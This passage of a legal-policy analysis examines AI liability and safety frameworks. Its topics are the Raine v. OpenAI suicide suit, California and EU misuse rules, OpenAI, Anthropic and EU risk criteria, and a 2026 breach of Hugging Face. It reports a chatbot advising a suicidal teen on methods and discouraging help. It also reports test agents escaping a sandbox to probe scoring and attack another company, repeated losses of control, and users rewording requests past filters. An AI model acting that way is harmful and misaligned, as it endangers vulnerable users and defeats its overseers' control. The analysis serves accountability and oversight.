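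How strictly the standard is applied depends on who applies it, and under a voluntary framework that is usually the company's own management. Managers who want to release a model may accept an argument that an outsider would reject. Independent reviewers can help if they can see the evidence and publish their disagreement.

### What an injured person has to prove

American plaintiffs usually make several claims after an injury. Design defect and failure to warn are commonly strict liability claims, which can succeed even if the manufacturer wasn't careless, while a negligence claim requires carelessness. California's rules are especially important for AI companies because dozens of suits against OpenAI are in the state's courts.

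In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court set out two ways to prove a design defect. One is the consumer expectations test, which requires the plaintiff to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Ayanian notes that one family suing OpenAI relies on this test. The court later limited the test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Although many jurors have used a chatbot, few know what to expect when a distressed teenager talks to one for months.

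Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, considering how likely and serious the harm was and whether a safer design was feasible. This resembles Learned Hand's formula, except that the manufacturer has to supply the evidence. The court gave the manufacturer this burden partly because it has most of the technical information.

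| Claim or defence in California | What the injured person has to prove | What the company has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect, consumer expectations | The product was less safe than consumers expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use or misuse, and this caused harm | Nothing, unless it raises a defence |
| Design defect, risk-benefit | The design caused harm | The benefits of the design outweigh its risks |
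| Strict liability, failure to warn | Experts knew or could have known of a danger in foreseeable use, ordinary users would not recognise it, and the lack of an adequate warning caused harm | Nothing, unless it raises a defence |
| Negligence | The company was careless, and this caused harm | Nothing, unless it raises a defence |
| Misuse defence | Nothing | The misuse was too extraordinary to foresee and was the sole cause of harm |

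California's model jury instructions describe the misuse needed to avoid liability as "so highly extraordinary" that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it. Stepping on an oven door would be unlikely to qualify. The misuse must also be the only cause of the harm, as the California Supreme Court held in *Campbell v. Southern Pacific* (1978). If a foreseeable misuse and a defect both contributed, the company is still liable, but a jury can reduce the award by the user's share of the fault. If the user was 30 per cent at fault, a $10 million award would fall to $7 million.

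If the evidence about foreseeability is evenly balanced, a plaintiff who relies on consumer expectations would lose, because the plaintiff has to prove that the use was foreseeable. In a risk-benefit case, the company's misuse defence would fail on the same evidence.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known test of this defence began on 26 August 2025, when Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes it as the first suit of its kind against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family as he confided in it. Their claims include wrongful death, design defects and failure to warn, according to the news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

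According to Fortune (2025), Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and everyday questions, and later to talk about his mental health. His parents allege that he told it about suicidal thoughts in December 2024 and that it answered his questions about methods, sometimes offering crisis resources but often not. After he attempted suicide in March 2025, it allegedly advised him on hiding the signs. In the chat logs in the suit, the model, GPT-4o, also discouraged him from seeking professional help and offered to help with a suicide note.

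According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. The flags are important evidence of foreseeability because they concern this user and predate his death. They don't prove that any employee knew about him, since software did the flagging.

In its answer on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. To the extent that anything could count as a cause, it blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by the technology news site TechSpot. The company cited terms that forbid users to seek advice about self-harm, and a clause telling them not to rely on its output as their only source of truth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*,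 OpenAI also accuses Adam of deliberately working around its safety filters.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) on the same day as its answer, promising to start with the facts and to handle private information sensitively. The company accuses the family of quoting selectively and has given the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check either account.

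### The coordinated cases

Seven similar suits followed in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the state's courts to handle them together with *Raine*. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request and added four more cases, for a total of twelve. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case, opposed it. The judge also paused all the cases until a coordination judge took over, so the Raines had to wait even though they had sued months before most of the others.

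The group of cases before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest cases is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and died in April 2026. His father alleges that the chatbot drew him into dark philosophical conversations without being asked to. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says Mathias had no history of mental health problems.

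If that is true, OpenAI will find it harder to blame earlier risk factors than it does in *Raine*. But the Habibs may find it harder to prove that OpenAI should have recognised that Mathias was vulnerable. They would have to rely more on showing that harm to teenagers in general was foreseeable, or on what he told the chatbot in his last weeks.

In their petition for coordination, the lawyers base their case on the product's design. They object to its memory for intimate details, human-like manner, tendency to agree with users and constant availability, and call such choices "foreseeably harmful to vulnerable users". This focus on design makes the users' behaviour less central. A lonely person who talks to a friendly chatbot every night is using it much as its designers would expect.

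### Does the misuse defence work?

For misuse to defeat the Raines' product claims completely, all of the following would have to be true:

1. OpenAI's terms forbade what Adam did.
2. A use that the terms forbid is a misuse of the product.
3. OpenAI could not reasonably have foreseen this misuse.
4. The misuse was the sole cause of Adam's death.
5. California law excuses a manufacturer when an unforeseeable misuse is the sole cause of harm.

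California law clearly supports the last premise, but the rule applies to products, and OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT isn't a product. The company may argue both because defendants can plead alternative defences.

OpenAI can reasonably say that its terms forbade at least some of Adam's requests. But ChatGPT was also designed to handle conversations like his by offering crisis resources, and it is odd to call a conversation misuse when the product has a planned response to it. The terms are also a contract, which binds a teenager only weakly because minors can cancel most contracts in California. They don't define what counts as misuse in product law, so a breach of them is at most some evidence of misuse.

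The weakest premise is that OpenAI could not have foreseen the misuse. OpenAI had banned it, so the company had evidently thought of it. It had also built filters for conversations about self-harm, and its software had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages. OpenAI would find it very difficult to persuade a jury that a suicidal teenager confiding in a chatbot was a "highly extraordinary" event.

OpenAI could reply that "unforeseeable use" was only one item in a long list, and that defendants list every possible defence in an answer because they may lose any they leave out. That is a fair reason not to treat the phrase as OpenAI's considered opinion. OpenAI could also argue that predicting questions about self-harm is different from predicting months of disguised requests that get past the filters. As with the oven door, a more specific description makes the misuse harder to foresee. But people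 often reword refused requests, and doing so takes no special skill, which makes it more like reaching around a machine's guard than sawing the guard off.

OpenAI might also argue that companies will stop banning dangerous uses if every ban counts as an admission. The "should have known" standard limits this problem, as it does with testing. A ban also proves only that the company foresaw the use, and the company can admit that and still argue that its precautions were reasonable. OpenAI's evidence supports that argument better than it supports a claim that the use was unforeseeable, although under the risk-benefit test OpenAI would have to prove that its design was worth the risk.

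### What caused the death

OpenAI's points about causation are more substantial. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the company cites Adam's statement to ChatGPT that he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times.

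The risk factors make it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but they don't settle the question, because a vulnerable person can still be harmed by someone else's fault. In California, a plaintiff generally has to show that a defect was a substantial factor in the harm, not the only one. A jury could accept everything OpenAI says about Adam's history and still find that the chatbot made his death more likely. The misuse defence depends on the much stronger claim that his misuse alone was responsible. Because illness isn't misuse, a long history of suicidal thoughts doesn't obviously support that claim.

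The referrals are good evidence that the safeguards did something. But if there were about 100 and all of them followed flagged messages, roughly 277 of the 377 flagged messages got no referral. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from opposing sides and some messages may not have needed a referral. What ChatGPT wrote around the referrals matters more, since a helpline number does little good if the next answer discourages the user from talking to anyone. Each referral also shows that the system had detected a risk, which supports the argument that OpenAI took care but weakens any argument that the harm was unforeseeable.

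If Adam disguised his intentions, as OpenAI argues, that could explain why some safeguards failed. It might also reduce any damages, although California law compares a minor's conduct with that of a reasonably careful young person of the same age and experience. The transcripts should show how convincing the disguise was. A made-up story might mislead a well-designed system in a new conversation, but it should not after weeks of messages about suicide.

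### What courts have ruled so far

The most important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, a mother sued Character.AI's developer and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that he had become addicted to the app. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the mother's claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

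Under this approach, a missing age check is clearly a matter of design. A sentence that encourages despair is closer to expression, but a developer may have trained the model in a way that makes such sentences likely. Much of the argument in the OpenAI cases will probably be about whether a harmful conversation is closer to design or to expression.

The defendants in *Garcia* also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words and users' right to receive them. Courts have accepted similar arguments about art. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed a musician's songs for their son's suicide, because the songs were protected and the death was not a foreseeable result of them. Unlike a singer, who records one song for everyone and can't hear the listener, a chatbot composes its reply after reading what a particular user has typed,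 which affects both whether its words are protected and whether the harm is foreseeable.

Judge Conway said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She left the question open, though Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the case, reads her statement as a finding that the output is unprotected because no human intended it. The parties settled in January 2026, so there was no trial or appeal. Her order may persuade other judges but doesn't bind them.

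OpenAI is now making similar arguments in the suits over the Florida State University shooting. It argues that chatbots aren't liable for criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

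Whether ChatGPT is a product also affects who has the burden of proof. If it is a service, the families suing OpenAI lose their strict liability claims, and with them the risk-benefit test that puts the burden on the company. They could still sue for negligence. In 2023, a California judge ruled that social media platforms were not products but let young users' negligence claims continue. For a negligence claim, however, the families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, largely from records that OpenAI holds.

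OpenAI also failed to stop a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to dismiss or pause the case in favour of the state proceedings. The ruling addressed the overlap between the cases, not who was at fault.

### Florida's suit and eight more

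State governments have found a way to make foreseeability less important. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI of deceptive and unfair practices and of creating a public nuisance. It also seeks to hold Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally liable. Much of the complaint is about advertising. Florida alleges that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and promoted it as able to do nearly anything, while tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state were using it.

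For a deception claim, Florida mainly has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead reasonable consumers. OpenAI can't defend against that claim by showing that a user broke its terms. If anything, common misuse would help the state, because it is harder to advertise a product as safe for teenagers when they regularly use it in dangerous ways. Foreseeability does matter when Florida asks for civil penalties, because the state must then show that OpenAI knew or should have known its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

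*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October 2026, with large passages in common. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe without good grounds. They also allege that its safeguards are easy to get around, and they cite whistleblowers and internal critics as evidence that the company should have known of the dangers.

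### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly includes software as a product, while American courts are still debating whether it is one. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, although a substantial modification can bring an older product under the new directive.

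A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use", which, according to a recital, includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The recital's example is the behaviour of children, so a 15-year-old who ignores an age limit could well be a foreseeable user. A company's terms cannot exclude its liability to an injured person, but a court can reduce the compensation if that person was partly at fault.

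The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination alone, so an applicant whom a recruiter's chatbot ranked unfairly would have to rely on other laws. People injured by the graduate's weapon could in principle claim against the developer. The graduate's crime wouldn't reduce the developer's liability if a defect also contributed to the injuries, but the victims would first have to show that people are entitled to expect a chatbot to resist such requests.

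Under the directive, claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Because foreseeable use is part of the test for a defect, they have to prove that too. The directive has no separate misuse defence that the company would have to prove, so on this point it is less favourable to claimants than California's rule. It helps them mainly by requiring courts to presume a defect in certain situations.

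Suppose the 15-year-old's parents sue in Europe. If their evidence makes the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as chat logs and test results, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the parents show that the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use. A chatbot that gradually encourages despair may not be obviously malfunctioning, so the malfunction presumption would probably help them less.

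Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the parents to prove a defect or its link to the death, even after disclosure. They then need to show only that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. That is hard to argue when its own filters were meant to prevent the danger.

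The presumption makes more of a difference in countries such as Germany, where a judge ordinarily has to be convinced that a fact is true. Parents there could win by showing that a defect probably contributed to the death, even if nobody could explain how the model produced the messages their child read. The presumption might add little under the usual American standard of "more likely than not", which sounds close to "likely".

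## How definitions decide which harms are tested

Courts consider what a developer should have foreseen after someone has been harmed, but the developer has to choose which harms to test for before a release. It can foresee many more harms than it has time to study, so developers and regulators shorten the list with further conditions, such as how many people a harm must affect and whether it is measurable. Even a highly foreseeable harm can go untested if it fails one of these conditions.

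OpenAI's own 2025 estimates imply that about 1.2 million people a week show heightened attachment to ChatGPT, so emotional dependence on a chatbot is hard to call unforeseeable. Yet the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, requires no test for it. OpenAI runs such tests anyway, but it could drop them, or release a model that did badly, without violating the framework.

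### OpenAI's five criteria

The framework sets thresholds only for what OpenAI calls tracked categories. Since April 2025 these have been biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI announced the current selection rules in a post, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). To qualify, a risk has to meet all five criteria:

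1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model ends with thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or with economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
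5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Three of the criteria require severe harm, because the first two refer to it as well as the severity criterion itself. A smaller harm can therefore fail all three, even if it happens every day and would be easy to test for. The criteria don't include likelihood, so a catastrophe needs only a plausible path, whereas Judge Learned Hand's negligence test multiplied the gravity of an accident by its probability.

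It is less clear how OpenAI would count deaths that happen separately. Suppose emotional dependence contributed to the death of one user in 400,000 each year. Among 800 million users, that would be 2,000 deaths. California's law would not count them because they don't come from a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no such condition, so the total could reach its minimum. Dependence would probably still fail the fifth criterion, since the deaths would be spread over a year and OpenAI could change the model in the meantime.

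The comparison with 2021 excludes harms that people could cause just as easily without AI. A stalker could have written a fake psychological report about his victim in 2021, but he would have needed time and some skill, whereas a chatbot can write fifty in an afternoon. OpenAI also counts outcomes that are new in scale or cost, so stalking might meet this criterion but not the one for severity.

### Anthropic's limit to catastrophic risk

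Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers only catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company uses the term "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and deals with statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate documents. It addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

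An attack that killed sixty people would count as a catastrophe under California law but might not under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic would then have to address it in a compliance document. OpenAI similarly sets a high threshold in its main framework and a lower one in the framework it wrote for regulators.

Anthropic's wording is more flexible than OpenAI's because it sets no numerical threshold. A wave of cyberattacks that made people stop trusting their banks could count as destabilising before anyone had added up the damage. But without a threshold, outsiders can't easily show that the company has left out a harm it should have included.

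### The Code's two lists

The EU's Code of Practice has a short list of risks and a long one. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess the four risks on the short list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they compile a list from broad types of risk, including risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society. The analysis gives examples such as major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. The Code's examples also include public mental health and discrimination.

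A provider can't dismiss a risk on one list, such as cyber offence, as irrelevant, but it can consider a risk on the other, such as public mental health, and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. It then has nothing to test. For example, a provider might argue that dependence isn't specific to the most advanced models, because people also grow attached to much weaker companion bots. The opposite argument seems at least as good, since a more capable model can remember more and hold a more convincing conversation. The AI Office sees the provider's reasons only after the provider has made this judgment.

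Once signatories accept a risk as systemic, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) often requires them to use state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule the risk out. If a provider had accepted dependence as a systemic risk, a quick questionnaire about users' moods would not be enough.

The safety chapter also applies only to providers of the most advanced models, according to a statement by the Code's chairs reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The chairs give OpenAI's o3 as an example from 2025. A small firm that runs a companion app on an older model has no duties under this chapter, although its customers may be especially likely to become dependent.

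### Persuasion in and out of the frameworks

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its framework for tracking "catastrophic risks". The four tracked categories were cybersecurity, weapons, model autonomy and persuasion, so OpenAI had to rate its frontier models on persuasion. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o as borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories. Under the framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated high with its safeguards in place.

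OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. It said that the framework covers only severe harms as OpenAI defines them, and that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria. It planned to deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

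That last point is reasonable, since one company's tests can't protect an election from every other company's chatbot. But the definition of severe harm is based on deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, so it isn't obvious how a stolen election would qualify. A chatbot that deceived two million voters might injure nobody and cause no measurable financial loss. Persuasion was no less foreseeable in 2025 than in 2023, but OpenAI had changed the conditions for including a risk.

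The EU's Code appeared less than three months later, with harmful manipulation among its four specified risks. The Code's definition mainly concerns influence over large populations or important decision-makers, so it covers the deceived voters but not a single lonely user. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) included harmful manipulation in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it published for regulators. It added that the *Preparedness Framework*, which still omits persuasion, "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

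The newer document defines systemic risk by much the same single-incident threshold as California's law, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. If OpenAI applies that definition to manipulation, the threshold may exclude much of the restored category. For example, a campaign that misleads voters one conversation at a time would be hard to classify as a systemic risk.

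Companies that accept harmful manipulation as a risk category still have to work out what to test. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Code's signatories discussed at a taskforce meeting how to identify manipulation scenarios. Developers must therefore assess a specified risk even when they don't yet agree on what to look for.

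### Four harms, filter by filter

The table applies each filter to four foreseeable harms. The entries for OpenAI's criteria are partly judgment calls, because the company hasn't published decisions on most of these harms.

| Filter | A weapon made with the model's help | Emotional dependence | Stalking with generated documents | An agent that breaks into another company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: plausible path to severe harm | Yes | Only through many separate cases | No | Yes |
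| OpenAI: measurable | Yes | Partly; OpenAI already scores replies | Partly; a test of replies is easy to write | Yes for hacking skill; harder for unprompted behaviour |
| OpenAI: severe | Yes, if it could kill thousands | Only if separate deaths add up | No | Yes at its worst; most break-ins are far smaller |
| OpenAI: net new | Yes, for a novice | Arguable | Arguable, because of the lower cost | Yes |
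| OpenAI: instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Probably not | Partly | Yes; nobody can recall copied data |
| Anthropic: catastrophic | Yes, if the damage could be catastrophic | No | No | Only if it could lead towards a global catastrophe |
| Code: specified risks | Yes | No, unless it is part of large-scale manipulation | No | Yes, as cyber offence or loss of control |
| Code: longer list | Yes | Yes, under public mental health | Privacy is on the list, but one victim is too few | Yes |
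| Documents that require a test | OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's policy and the Code | The Code, if the developer finds the risk systemic | None of them | OpenAI's framework and the Code for hacking skill; the Code for loss of control |

The graduate's weapon passes every filter only if it could kill a great many people. The bomb that killed six people at the World Trade Center in 1993 would have fallen below every numerical threshold in these documents. A developer could reasonably foresee that someone will ask a chatbot for help with a bomb of that size, yet the documents would not require it to measure how much the chatbot helps. In practice, tests for larger weapons measure some of that help.

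Emotional dependence is the most likely of the four harms to affect the 15-year-old. If the developer decides that the risk to public mental health isn't systemic, no document requires a test for emotional dependence.

Stalking meets none of the definitions, mainly because each case has so few victims. Yet a developer could test in an afternoon for documents like the report that Jane Doe's former boyfriend allegedly generated about her. Testers would play a user fixated on a former partner, ask for a clinical-sounding assessment of that person by name, and count how often the model writes one.

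By contrast, the scenario of an agent breaking into another company passes most of the filters. Developers test for it, at least in part, and one of those tests led to an attack.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, without any user asking them to. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet, but they got out. OpenAI first said the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The evaluator METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored it.

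Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own test. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The damage was far below OpenAI's severity floor.

Cybersecurity is a tracked category, so the severity floor had not excluded the danger from OpenAI's programme. The gap was in what the framework measures and when its safeguards begin. Its cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, but a good score on a hacking test doesn't show whether an agent will attack a stranger without being told to.

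The timing of the required safeguards made this worse. Under the framework, a model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and in cybersecurity also before large-scale internal use. Only a Critical model needs them throughout development. But OpenAI has to test a model to learn its capability level, and it tests versions that rarely refuse, because refusals would hide what the model can do. It therefore had to decide how carefully to run the test before it knew the result. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

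OpenAI had described much of this danger in its 2025 framework. The framework includes "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack through many steps without human direction. OpenAI also warned that a model able to evade sandboxing or monitoring could undermine its efforts to track every other risk. But it considered the threat model for autonomy too immature, so it made long-range autonomy a research category, which has no threshold of its own. A model with High capability in a tracked category needed a report on safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions), but OpenAI designed these reports around planned deployments.

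When the framework came out, AI Lab Watch welcomed its new coverage of misalignment during internal use, but called the proposed safeguards inadequate and was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity.

California's AI law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED, for two reasons. Large developers have to report a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody or causes catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

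The first reason is strong because, although the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, this one killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The second is more debatable because the statute's exclusion is for evaluations meant to elicit deception against the developer's controls, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Still, an incident of that kind counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the state would have had to establish.

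The EU definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse fits the attack even less well, because nobody was using a product. The Code's "loss of control" describes it much better. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or prototyping before they reach the market, so it is unclear how far the Code would cover an unreleased model in a test.

### What California says was foreseeable

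On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Neither law requires a minimum number of deaths. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the attack, which involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, was "entirely foreseeable".

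The argument combines what OpenAI allegedly knew with what it allegedly did. OpenAI allegedly knew that its models could find unknown security flaws and carry out attacks by themselves, and that they sometimes act destructively or deceptively to finish a task. It allegedly removed their safeguards for testing, used an environment with exploitable flaws and failed to watch closely. In the weeks before the attack, it also allegedly "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already left the testing environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.

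California claims that an agent with these abilities, tested in this way, would sooner or later attack somebody, so it doesn't need to show that anyone could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. As in the oven door case, the general description makes the harm easier to foresee. It also fits the precaution California has in mind, because a secure and closely watched sandbox protects every possible victim.

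The earlier escapes are the strongest part of the case if records confirm their dates. Other evidence suggests that people in the industry expected something similar. Hugging Face wrote that the intrusion matched an "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, and OpenAI's first security hire told KQED that this kind of behaviour had been a focus of their work there. In an earlier test, a researcher asked a version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape an isolated system, and the model went further than asked.

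The number of incidents is harder to interpret. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The difference bears on whether OpenAI misled the public. Only incidents that happened before the July attack, and that OpenAI knew about at the time, help show that the attack was foreseeable. Attacks that OpenAI and others have discovered since July don't show what OpenAI should have expected before then.

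OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The complaint about unequal treatment may be fair, but the argument could help California, because OpenAI would find it harder to call the attack a surprise if every major lab had identified the problem before July.

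California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, make it repay money it obtained improperly, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if it also counted misleading statements to individual customers. Orders to change its practices would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than the penalties.

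OpenAI has begun to change its definitions. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023, because the framework no longer fits the systems the company builds. The existing version was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

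OpenAI had already introduced stricter monitoring for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It now monitors every such run on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin estimates that this increases the computing a job needs by roughly 20 per cent. The monitoring depends on a model's general capability, so OpenAI doesn't first have to decide which category of harm the model belongs to.

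### Why developers keep the scope narrow

Developers have good reason not to put every foreseeable harm into a safety framework, because a team that has to investigate many harms will have less time for the few that could kill thousands of people. OpenAI set its severity bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the risks it considers most important.

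The consequences of a rating are another reason to keep the list of harms short. A High rating can hold up a release, and a Critical one can halt development. If every foreseeable harm could trigger these ratings, a developer could hardly release anything, and its managers would soon treat the ratings as a formality. The listed harms should also be measurable, because a promise to stop when a model becomes "too persuasive" has little effect if nobody can tell when that has happened.

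A simple comparison of expected deaths seems to count against the severity floor. With invented figures for illustration, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people means an average of half a death a year. A chatbot that contributes to one death a year for every ten million users would contribute to 80 a year among 800 million users. In this example, the harm below the floor involves 160 times as many expected deaths.

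But the figure for the attack could be badly wrong. If a pandemic killed five million people instead of 5,000, the average would rise to 500 deaths a year. Developers can also learn from a series of separate incidents and correct the product, whereas the first engineered pandemic might leave no chance to correct anything. This is the best argument for OpenAI's fifth criterion, but it depends on someone counting the incidents and having the authority to act on them.

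### Harms with no owner

Developers say other teams deal with the lesser harms, and this is often true. OpenAI tests for emotional reliance, and Anthropic tests conversations about self-harm, though both fall outside the frameworks' main concerns. Usage policies also forbid harassment and many other abuses that no framework mentions.

The arrangement works less well when a harm could belong to several teams. Doe's case, as she describes it, involved delusions, a weapons flag and harassment, so a mental health team, a weapons team or an abuse team could have taken charge of it. If her account is right, a ban on harassment existed but nobody made sure it protected her.

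Leaving a harm out of the framework also has a legal effect, because California's duty to follow a published framework doesn't cover tests that a company runs under other policies. The company can make such a test easier to pass, or drop it, without amending the framework. A developer could answer that a legal duty would discourage it from trying new tests. That concern is fair while the methods are crude, but less convincing for a test the company has used on several releases.

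The public may not notice what a framework leaves out. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, warned of a "false sense of security" when he vetoed an earlier bill that covered only the largest models. Filtering harms by severity carries a similar risk. A parent who reads that a model has passed its safety framework might assume that someone checked how it treats teenagers, even though the framework didn't require it.

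### When measurement decides importance

The measurability criterion can exclude even the worst harms. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked categories to its research categories. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that builders also need scarce materials and specialised equipment. These are sensible reasons to expect ordinary tests to reveal less, but the harm is no less important, and OpenAI still trains its models to refuse requests for help with nuclear weapons and checks whether they do.

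How well a harm can be measured also depends on what a company chooses to measure. Biological risk has good tests because developers paid experts to design them. A harm that nobody tracks gets less of this work, so it stays hard to measure and remains untracked. OpenAI's research categories are meant to break this cycle by funding better threat models and tests. But all five categories concern a model's autonomy, its behaviour towards its overseers, or nuclear and radiological weapons, and none concerns harm to individual users.

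OpenAI was scoring its models on emotional reliance by October 2025, although the concept sounds too vague to test. This suggests that which harms are testable can change quickly. The scores are imperfect, as are uplift studies for biological weapons.

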